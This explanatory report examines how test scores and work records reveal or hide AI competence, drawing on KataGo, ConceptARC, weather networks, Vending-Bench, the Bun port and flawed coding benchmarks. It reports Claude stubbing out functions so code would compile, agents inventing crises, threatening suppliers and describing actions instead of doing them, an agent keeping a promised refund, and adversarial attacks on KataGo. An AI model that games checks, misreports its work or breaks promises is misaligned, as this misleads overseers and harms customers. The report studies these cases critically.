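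Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. After they blocked that trick, a new attacker lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did nothing to save the ring until it was too late. This attacker won all 1,048 games against a KataGo that did not search ahead, 95.7% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, and 72% when it examined ten million. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo, when examining 4,096 positions per move, is already much stronger than the best human players.

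Even amateurs beat the attacker at Go. It beat KataGo only because it had found positions that KataGo misjudges. The same strategy also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it without help from a computer.

KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repairs by training the attacker further. A new version won 65% of games against KataGo's network of December 2023, at 4,096 positions per move. The developer added examples of that attack in February 2024, but another version won 56% of games against the network of May 2024, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The shapes were new, but people could deal with all of them easily. So the repairs made KataGo harder to beat without removing the weakness. These figures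 are more than two years old, and today's networks may be even harder to beat.

KataGo clearly has a model of the game. When it searches, it works out exactly how each move changes the board, and nothing about the board is hidden from it. But to estimate whether a group is safe, its network uses something that correlates with safety in ordinary games but not when the group forms a ring. Presumably the search doesn't correct the mistake because it concentrates on continuations that the network rates as promising, and these seldom include a timely rescue of stones that seem safe.

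### The rule behind a right answer

Researchers can also ask a system how it arrived at its answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, did this with 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. Each puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids that illustrate a rule, such as "remove the top and bottom objects", and a new grid where the solver must apply it. The designers chose rules that are simple for people and depend on concepts such as "inside" or "above".

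Several rules can fit the same examples. In one puzzle, overlapping shapes form a stack and the intended rule concerns the shape at the bottom. Claude Sonnet 4 instead chose the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of squares of that colour divided by the area of the smallest rectangle around them. The bottom shape tends to have a low density because other shapes cover parts of it. Choosing by density would have given the right answer on every test grid for that puzzle, but after a small change to the shapes, density would no longer indicate which one is at the bottom.

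Beger and colleagues gave the puzzles as text to three reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem before answering. They classified the rule that each model stated with its answer, as well as rules from an earlier study of people, who had seen the puzzles as pictures. The last four columns of the table divide up the right answers.

| Solver | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits the examples | Wrong rule | Could not classify |
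|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of the right answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure rises only to 9% when rules that nobody could classify are excluded. But most of the models' right answers came with the intended rule.

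Beger and colleagues found that the rule a system stated matched the accompanying grid in more than 90% of the cases they checked, whether or not the grid was right. The stated rule is therefore a reasonable guide to how the system produced the grid, although the system could have produced it another way and then found a rule to describe it.

When the models received pictures instead of text, their answer grids became much less accurate than their stated rules. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, and Gemini got 5.8% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 23.5%. The models often misread the picture, for example by getting the size of the grid wrong, so a system can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the concept under test.

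In the text version, a digit stands for each colour, and some of the unintended rules used the digits as numbers, for instance by choosing the colour with the larger one. The researchers tested whether a newer model, GPT-5.2, relied on this shortcut by replacing the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#". Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1, the puzzle collection that inspired ConceptARC, and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. This was a preliminary experiment, and some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar format rather than the loss of the shortcut. Still, GPT-5.2 solved about four-fifths as many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without the digits as with them.

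Another way to catch a shortcut is to give each puzzle more test grids. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) made 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23%.

If the model either found a fully general rule for a puzzle or failed on every grid, it would have solved all ten grids in about 63% of the puzzles. If it had an independent 63% chance on each grid, it would have solved all ten in about 1% (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). The real figure lies between these, which suggests that the model has a reliable rule for some puzzles and, for many others, a partial rule or a good rule that it applies inconsistently.

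Mondorf and colleagues also trained a much smaller network from scratch on the puzzles. It solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles when given three worked examples per puzzle, and in 58% when given 24. One would expect this improvement if shortcuts were part of the problem, because more examples rule out more of the shortcuts that fit the first three.

Qwen3.5-27B's activations also partly reflect the operation a puzzle calls for, such as recolouring or moving an object. Puzzles with the same operation tend to produce similar activations even when their grids look very different. Given two puzzles with the same operation and a third with a different one, the matching pair is closer together 73% of the time at the best layer, compared with 50% by chance. Controlling for visual similarity lowers this only to about 72%. Mondorf and colleagues did not change the activations, so they could not tell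 whether the model uses this information to solve the puzzles.

### What a failure shows

People use shortcuts too. Von Osten's visitors took right answers as a sign of arithmetic, which works well enough with schoolchildren. Studdiford and Lupyan (2025), in *Wrong for the Right Reason?*, asked language models and people about everyday situations. The language models were sometimes right for the wrong reason, and at other times made seemingly catastrophic mistakes by applying the wrong model of the situation, often in human-like ways.

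This is a good reply to the argument that a system represents nothing because it used a shortcut, since the same argument would apply to people. It is also a reason to give people and machines the same test. The people who solved the ConceptARC puzzles saw colours, and Beger and colleagues acknowledged that people might also have used numerical shortcuts if they had seen digits. But shortcuts are no safer when people use them, since a doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from the hospital's name would also do worse in Indiana.

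How much a failure proves depends on how well the system still performs once the indicator no longer helps. Hans got 3 out of 31 answers right, which is what one might expect from luck, so it is reasonable to conclude that he had no model of numbers, or at least none that he used. The X-ray network still did much better than chance in Indiana, and KataGo still played superhuman Go against ordinary opponents. Their failures show that what they had learned about lungs or Go was incomplete. The taxi network that failed on long detours despite its coherent map is a similar case.

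Success on such a test is also limited evidence, because it rules out only the indicator that the researchers varied. If the drinks-machine agent notices the theft from a photograph, it doesn't depend on the stock report, but it might still depend on the photograph. Researchers could test for that by putting a picture of full shelves in front of the camera. Each test the agent passes makes it more plausible that its model is about the cans, but no number of tests can rule out every indicator.

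Newer systems may also pass tests that older ones failed. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that GPT-4 solved 25% of the ConceptARC puzzles. Two years later, o3 solved three times that share. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses an earlier Apple study of failures in reasoning models. He attributes the failures to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The researchers interviewed for the article agreed that such failures, especially those in smaller open models, may not occur in the newest systems.

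o3's use of unintended rules does not show that the strongest current models use them as often. But a higher score on the same puzzles would not show that they use them less, because an unintended rule can give the right answer. The puzzles have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have been trained on them. The models that Mondorf and colleagues tested averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on new ones, although the new ones may also be harder. With KataGo, each repair addressed attacks that its developer had already seen, and researchers found the remaining weakness only by training a new attacker against the repaired program.

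## Records of AI systems at work

Records of AI systems at work show how they deal with conditions that nobody arranged as a test, such as storms, late deliveries and unusual computers. In an experiment, researchers decide which indicator to separate from its target. These records now exist for weather forecasts, small shops and large programming jobs. In all three, the system receives only numbers or text about the things it has to predict or change.

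### Storms missing from the training data

A conventional weather forecast uses the laws of physics to calculate how the present atmosphere will change, while a forecasting network learns a substitute for that calculation from past weather. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a network that Google DeepMind has run live since June 2025. It receives two descriptions of the global atmosphere, six hours apart. Each lists 84 quantities, such as winds and temperatures at different heights, for every point on a grid of points about 28 km apart. The network outputs the same quantities for six hours later, along with the position, wind speed and size of any tropical cyclone. It then uses this output as the next input, and 60 such steps make a 15-day forecast.

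On storms from 2023 and 2024, the AI system's predictions of a cyclone's position five days ahead were off by 230 km on average, compared with 370 km for the physics-based system of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), the leading system for this task. The AI system also predicted wind speeds better than an American physics-based model built for hurricanes, which has a much finer grid. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using the AI system during the 2025 season.

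*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, a network closely related to WeatherNext Cyclones, on storms from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, FGN gave the storm's true position a higher probability than ECMWF's system did. But the strongest winds in its forecasts were too weak. Part of the reason may be that ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather on which most such networks train, underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. A network that learned ERA5 perfectly would still predict storms weaker than real ones. The designers of WeatherNext Cyclones knew that ERA5's winds were a poor indicator of real winds, so they also trained the network on a better one, a database of nearly 5,000 observed storms.

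People and physics-based models also prepare the network's input. ECMWF combines readings from buoys and satellites with an earlier physics-based forecast to produce the description from which the network starts, and the network never receives the readings themselves. If a buoy's pressure sensor fails, ECMWF's system has to catch the error, so the network's record is no evidence that the network could catch it.

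Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network can forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained two versions of FourCastNet, an earlier forecasting network, on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015. For one version, they removed every moment at which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones. For the other, they removed the same number of moments at random but kept the strong storms. They then tested both versions on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, defined as storms whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

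The comparison version forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed to forecast them. Its forecasts for Hurricane Lee, which reached Category 5 in 2023, showed the storm weakening at first and never brought the pressure below 980 hPa. When Sun and colleagues started it from a storm already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in that data. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable.

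Yet the two versions were about equally good at forecasting global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones, which depend mostly on large-scale winds that are not rare. No one could therefore have told from an ordinary record of forecasts which version could predict a Category 5 storm. In Chen and colleagues' example of falling objects, LOOK-UP at least has no answer when a time is missing from its table, whereas this network produced a plausible forecast of a moderate storm.

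The training data still contained many winter storms from outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hectopascals. But these storms get their energy differently from tropical cyclones, and their winds are arranged differently around the centre, so they did not help the network predict strong cyclones. The network did learn from strong cyclones in other oceans. When Sun and colleagues removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, or only from the North Atlantic, the network still predicted that Category 5 storms there would intensify, often to well below 970 hectopascals. For three of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, it did about as well as a network trained on all the data. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, a later study of Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024, takes its title from this kind of transfer between regions.

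The transfer suggests that the network had learned something about strong cyclones in general, rather than a separate pattern for each ocean. But it had not learned the physics. Above the lowest layer of air, the winds circling a cyclone roughly satisfy

*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *Z* is the height of a surface of constant pressure, *r* the distance from the storm's centre, *V* the wind speed, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *f* a number that depends on the Earth's rotation and the latitude. At 20 degrees north and 50 km from the centre, the surface must rise by about 5.4 metres per kilometre to balance a wind of 50 metres per second. Storms in ERA5 satisfy this equation. Storms in FourCastNet's forecasts did not satisfy it within about 200 km of the centre, whether or not the network had trained on strong storms. A network can therefore forecast Category 5 storms fairly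 well without reproducing the balance of forces within them.

In an essay on the experiment, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues connect it to the question of whether AI can really learn and understand. FourCastNet's failure is good evidence that its model of cyclones held only for the strengths in its training data. FourCastNet is an old network, though, and newer ones may do better. Chalumeau and colleagues found that in forecasts by FGN and another recent network, strong winds and low pressures go together much as they do in ECMWF's data, after correcting for the forecasts' generally weak winds. Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning performs poorly on extreme events. But nobody removed the strongest storms from these networks' training data, so their success does not show whether they could forecast storms stronger than any they were trained on.

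### An agent that keeps a shop

Some real experiments resemble the imaginary drinks machine discussed earlier in this report. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, set prices and keep the machine full. Every morning it receives a list of sales and a notice of any new email. It can check its bank balance and storeroom stock, and it gives written instructions to a second program that fills the machine and collects the cash. A formula based on price, weekday and weather determines what customers buy.

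In the most common kind of failure, the agent assumed that goods had arrived because their expected delivery date had come. A supplier confirmed an order and gave a date, and on the morning of that date the agent told the second program to fill the machine. The goods often came later in the day, so the storeroom was still empty and the second program reported an error. The agent could have solved the problem by checking the storeroom again in the afternoon.

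The initial error often led to others. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet searched for a support team that did not exist and announced that it was closing the business. When the daily fee continued, it reported the $2 charges to the FBI as a financial crime. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked the storeroom once, too early, and concluded that the supplier had kept its money. It sent increasingly extreme legal threats and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second. For about 1,300 messages, OpenAI's o3-mini described its actions instead of carrying them out. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered after hundreds of wasted messages, when it found that the delivery email was dated after its attempt to fill the machine.

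These agents did more than follow rules from message to action, because they had an expectation about the stock. The error message contradicted that expectation, so they had the evidence they needed to correct themselves. Most kept the false assumption and invented a system failure or a dishonest supplier to explain the error. The crew of Flight 6231 similarly explained away the stall warning. An agent also rereads its own recent messages at every step, so a message about a crisis becomes part of the evidence for the crisis. Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026), in *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, note that errors can compound when later decisions depend on a false estimate of the current state.

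The average results look much better than these stories. Over five runs each, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 in cash and goods, o3-mini with $907 and GPT-4o with $335. A person who tried the task once finished with $844. Claude sold nothing in its worst run. In its best run, it kept track of how many units of each product were left and how fast they sold, and discovered that sales rose at weekends, which the person did not discover. The best run is also consistent with Claude modelling only the readings, since the weekend pattern appears in the daily sales lists.

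Newer models earn far more than earlier ones. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor test, Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and has a version in which several agents compete. Andon Labs, the company behind both tests, reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000. An agent could hardly earn this much if it regularly mistook delivery dates for deliveries. But Andon Labs also reported that Claude had promised a customer a refund and then decided not to send it. The score is the money at the end, so money kept by withholding a refund counts as much as money from a sale. *AutoVend* argues more generally that final results alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

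In Anthropic's Project Vend, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month in spring 2025, while people from Andon Labs stocked the shelves. The agent told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and lost money overall. It also described a restocking conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. More can go wrong in a real shop than in a simulation like Vending-Bench, but customers and staff could also point out such mistakes, which Vending-Bench's simulated customers could not.

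### Half a million lines in eleven days

A programming agent receives unusually good indicators. A *compiler*, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, rejects code with many kinds of mistake and reports where they are. Tests then run the software and compare its behaviour with what the programmers wanted, though software that passes every test can still fail for its users.

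In May 2026 Jarred Sumner used Anthropic's Claude to translate Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig and that the translation took 11 days, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He has a stake in how the project is seen, because he created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in 2025.

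The main indicator was Bun's existing test suite. On one version of Linux, it has 60,624 tests, which make almost 1.4 million checks. The tests are written in a different language from both the old and new versions of Bun, so they could run unchanged on the new one.

At one point, Claude satisfied an indicator without doing the work. After the first draft, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors. Sumner had told Claude to get all the parts to compile, and Claude began replacing the functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins. This removed the errors, but the functions no longer did what they were supposed to do. Sumner noticed and changed the instructions for the copies of Claude that reviewed the work, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

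These reviewers were the main check besides the tests. At least two examined each change without seeing the reasoning of the copy that wrote it, and they had instructions to assume the change was wrong. One caught code that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice. Sumner also read much of the code himself alongside the original and confirmed that the tests were actually running. When all the tests finally passed, none had been deleted or skipped.

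The new version still had 19 known faults that the old one lacked, all since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but means something different. In one case, an instruction that updated a list was inside a check. Zig runs this kind of check in every version of a program, but Rust leaves it, and everything inside it, out of the version that users receive. The feature therefore worked for developers but sometimes broke for users. In another case, Claude had left a temporary number in place, which lowered the number of file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

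Use of the Rust version outside the project provided evidence that the tests could not. Anthropic has shipped it inside Claude Code, its programming tool, since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed a change apart from a slightly faster start on Linux. Willison (2026) independently confirmed part of this by searching the program on his own computer and finding the names of 563 Rust source files.

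Nineteen known faults amount to one for every 28,000 lines of the original, which is hard to explain if Claude was only matching how the code looked. It must have understood well what most of the code does in each language. But translation is a favourable case, because the old program already settled nearly every question about how the new one should behave. Claude did not have to work out what Bun's users need, because Sumner and his colleagues had already done that when they wrote the original and its tests.

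### Longer tasks

One successful project could be an exception. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has results for many tasks, mostly in software. It times skilled people on each task and then records how often an AI agent completes it. The *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve, which one can write as

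*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1, the agent completes 80% of tasks that take a person four hours and 20% of those that take 64 hours.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected an error that had made the figures for recent models up to 20% too high. In May 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. It published figures for GPT-5.6 Sol in June but did not consider them robust.

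This increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that success over long tasks is an illusion. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and any uncorrected mistake ruins it. An agent that succeeds half the time must either get each step right with a probability of about 0.9993 or find and correct its own mistakes, which the agents in the worst Vending-Bench runs failed to do.

Correcting mistakes doesn't always require a model of the target. A thermostat corrects its errors all winter using only temperature readings, and a programming agent can keep changing its code until the error messages stop. Many software tasks provide such messages at every step. A task's length in hours also doesn't correspond to goal depth in Richens and colleagues' theorem, since a long task may repeat the same few steps. Salman and colleagues report that METR found lower performance on less structured tasks. They also cite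 METR's warning that a 16-hour horizon does not mean that an agent can work alone for 16 hours, or that a company could hand over every shorter task.

### Unpublished failures and unrecorded help

People who publish accounts of AI at work have usually had some success with it. Suppose 100 teams try a translation like Sumner's and 20 succeed. If ten of the successful teams and two of the others write about it, the published success rate is 83%, although the true rate is 20%. Nobody knows the actual numbers, so the Bun port shows that such a project can succeed, but not how often.

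Tests on a fixed set of tasks avoid this problem. Salman and colleagues gave the same 100 tasks to two agent systems. OpenClaw fully completed 31% of them and NanoBot 25%. Users' impressions are also unreliable. In a METR experiment that Salman and colleagues describe, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well, some with AI tools from early 2025 and some without. They expected the tools to save time, but took 19% longer with them. A later METR study found signs that newer tools do save time, though it could not establish how much.

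A record of success also reflects the work of everyone who kept the indicators reliable. Sumner watched the translation for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions whenever he found a recurring mistake. If he had accepted the empty functions, successful compilation would no longer have indicated progress, and the tests would have had to expose the missing work later. His account does not compare this translation with one done without him or the reviewers, so it does not show how many such mistakes Claude would have found by itself.

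## What test scores can show about competence

A test score is only an indicator of competence, the underlying ability, even when the test counts failures as well as successes. It can overstate or understate that ability.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made the distinction between competence and performance central to his field in *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965). Most English speakers get lost in the sentence "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died." With a pencil and some time, they can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the rat and the rat died. They know the grammar, but they can't easily keep three unfinished clauses in memory, so a timed test on such sentences would understate their competence. Performance can also overstate competence. The horse Clever Hans seemed much better at arithmetic than he was because his questioners gave away the answers by moving their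 heads.

People who dislike a test score can attribute it to a shortcut if it is high or to an irrelevant obstacle if it is low. These explanations are often right, but each needs evidence. If a test's format is lowering a system's score, the score should rise when the same problems are presented in another format, as o3's did when it received abstract puzzles as text instead of pictures.

### Whether a test measures what it should

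A test has *construct validity* to the extent that its scores are good evidence about the thing it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly. Suppose a written test of stock-keeping has questions about deliveries and sales. Agents that do well on it should also do well on other tests of stock-keeping (*convergent validity*), and their scores should be less closely related to their scores on a spelling test (*discriminant validity*). If the stock-keeping scores are related just as closely to the spelling scores, the test may only measure how well an agent handles text. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

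For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences. Twenty-nine experts then reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark for language models. Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they wanted to measure, though nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 32.4% compared the models with people. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

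Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. On a test with 100 questions, a score of 80% has a standard error of four percentage points, so the difference between that score and another system's 84% could easily be due to chance.

A benchmark can mislead even when all its answers are correct. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a school mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its designers choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score does not predict how it would do with larger numbers. About a fifth of the benchmarks they reviewed also require answers in a structured format such as JSON, and a model may solve the problem but get the format wrong.

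The review covers papers only up to 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. When two reviewers read the same papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). A test may be valid even if the paper describing it gives no evidence of validity, but readers then have little reason to infer much from its scores.

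### Right definitions and wrong examples

School exams also cover only a few of the possible questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argued that exams work because people misunderstand a concept in only a few ways. Suppose everyone either knows that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, believes that the pattern is five, eight and five, or thinks that any three-line poem is a haiku. Then it is enough to ask whether a poem of five, eight and five syllables is a haiku. Only people who know the rule will answer no, but a machine that answers no for every poem would also pass.

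Mancoridis and colleagues defined a *keystone* as a minimal set of questions about a concept that a person can answer correctly only if they interpret the concept correctly. A system has *potemkin understanding* if it answers a keystone correctly but misinterprets the concept. The name comes from the fake villages that Prince Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* tested whether models that could define a concept could also use it. Seven language models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of their definitions were correct. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misjudged whether something was an example of it in about 28% of cases. They failed in 40% of cases when asked to produce an example, and in 40% when asked to edit one. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly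 but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it recognised that the word did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues gave examples of mistakes that they thought nobody who understood the concept would make. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that the study did not measure how often people make the same mistakes as the models. Students memorise definitions too, and if people who can define the sunk cost fallacy also misjudge a quarter of the examples, a definition isn't a keystone for people either. The study also tried a harder keystone that required several correct classifications as well as the definition. Models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples.

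Another objection in the post is that the paper doubles error rates so that a score of 1 means guessing. This makes the models look worse, but it applies only to the classification task, not the other two. Also, 40 of the psychology examples were Reddit posts labelled by behavioural scientists, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements.

Another part of the study doesn't need a comparison with people. The researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example of that concept. The models contradicted themselves in 11% of cases on average, from 1.5% for o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. These models are now old, and newer ones may be more consistent. But for the older models, a correct definition was a poor indicator of the ability to use the concept. This is not very surprising, since models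 learn from texts containing many definitions they can repeat.

### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of small, unfamiliar games. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

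The set-ups differ in their *harness*, the software that shows the model each stage of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can see of its earlier work. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. With the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and the software condenses the record when it gets too long. The two best scores also came from different settings for how much the model reasons. At the maximum setting, the scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter harness. With reasoning effort set to "none", they were 35.2% and 96.7%.

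OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the harness discarded its reasoning after each move and dropped old messages, and 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarised old messages. The network was the same both times, so much of the first failure came from something like the memory limit that stops readers from understanding the sentence about the rat. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results for Astra support the company's explanation.

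People disagree about whether the Standard harness puts an irrelevant obstacle in the model's way. ARC Prize thinks a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness, which makes choosing what to write down part of the ability under test. OpenAI replies that its models learn to work with their reasoning retained and run that way in its products. Chen and colleagues' approach requires specifying the system first. Astra with notes and Astra with a fuller memory are different systems, each with its own competence. Someone who wants to put Astra in charge of a shop should look at the score for the set-up the shop will use.

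Models should be compared using the same harness. As TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement.

How Astra played also counts strongly against the claim that it has no model at all. With the Provider Adapter, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, which would be hard to achieve by trial and error. It took notes on the positions of objects, the rules it had found and the moves it planned. In a third set-up, where it could run its own code, it wrote a program for one maze game that compared its predictions with what happened. This is weaker evidence about whether Astra can tell a reading from its target, because the games follow fixed rules and none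 of their displays ever breaks.

### Coding tests with faults of their own

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test for programming agents, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the repair. It then writes a fix, which must pass tests that the model cannot see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. In one flawed problem, the hidden tests require a function called "get_annotation". That name is not in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems without inside information, the highest honest score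 would be about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

But the benchmark's problems and solutions are public, and models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce some of the original fixes or descriptions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a setting that the description did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The benchmark therefore passed models that had seen the answer, while also failing some that had written good code.

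OpenAI then recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but retracted the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some of their tests are too strict, and others are so thin that an incomplete fix can pass. The best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have had to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. Some of those passes could be good guesses about what the tests required, but others may be incomplete fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

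The Decoder also suggests that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive for the first audit, since a benchmark with leaked answers can make OpenAI's rivals look better. That is possible, but the problems are public, so outsiders can check OpenAI's examples.

### What competence is

People can agree on every test score and still disagree about competence. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls, LOOK-UP and EQUATION, and two imaginary scientists who compare them. Dr Benchmark thinks LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding because it scores higher, but Dr Decode prefers EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time.

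One view is that competence consists entirely in behaving correctly over enough varied conditions. Chen and colleagues connect this with Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Holding this view doesn't require siding with Dr Benchmark, because LOOK-UP fails when given a time that is missing from its table. But it is hard to say how much variety is enough. If EQUATION predicts well for medium-sized objects in a vacuum, its ability may cover all falling objects or only medium-sized ones in a vacuum. More tests can narrow this down, but someone who has seen the formula has a better basis for predicting what will happen in untested conditions.

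Others think that competence also requires the right inner mechanism. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that looks up all its replies in tables, and argued that it could seem intelligent without being so. The difficulty with this view is saying which mechanisms are right. The mechanism must also guide behaviour. A pilot who flies by rote may be able to recite how an altimeter works, but that knowledge doesn't guide the flying.

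The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf warned in *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024) against the biases of dismissing a machine's way of solving a problem because it differs from ours and of overlooking obstacles that hide a machine's competence. They have a good point, since a pocket calculator can add even though it does so in binary. But asking for a mechanism doesn't always mean asking for a human one. LOOK-UP is weak because its table is finite, which would be a weakness even if people used tables too. Likewise, an agent could represent the cans in a drinks machine in a way that no human brain does.

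A stricter rule is that good behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless the system has a feature, such as grounding, that gives a theoretical reason to expect the ability. Its defenders want to guard against our tendency to attribute minds too readily. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, expressed the rule in terms of probabilities and argued that it has the absurd consequence that failing a test would be evidence that a system has the feature.

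A simpler problem arises for anyone who counts failures against a system but gives it no credit for successes. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a system has some ability and a 60% chance that it will pass a test. If a failure would lower the first figure to 30%, a pass has to raise it to about 63%, because the two possible results must average out to what you believe now:

0.6 × 0.63 + 0.4 × 0.30 ≈ 0.50

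If systems without an ability pass a test nearly as often as systems with it, a pass is only weak evidence of the ability.

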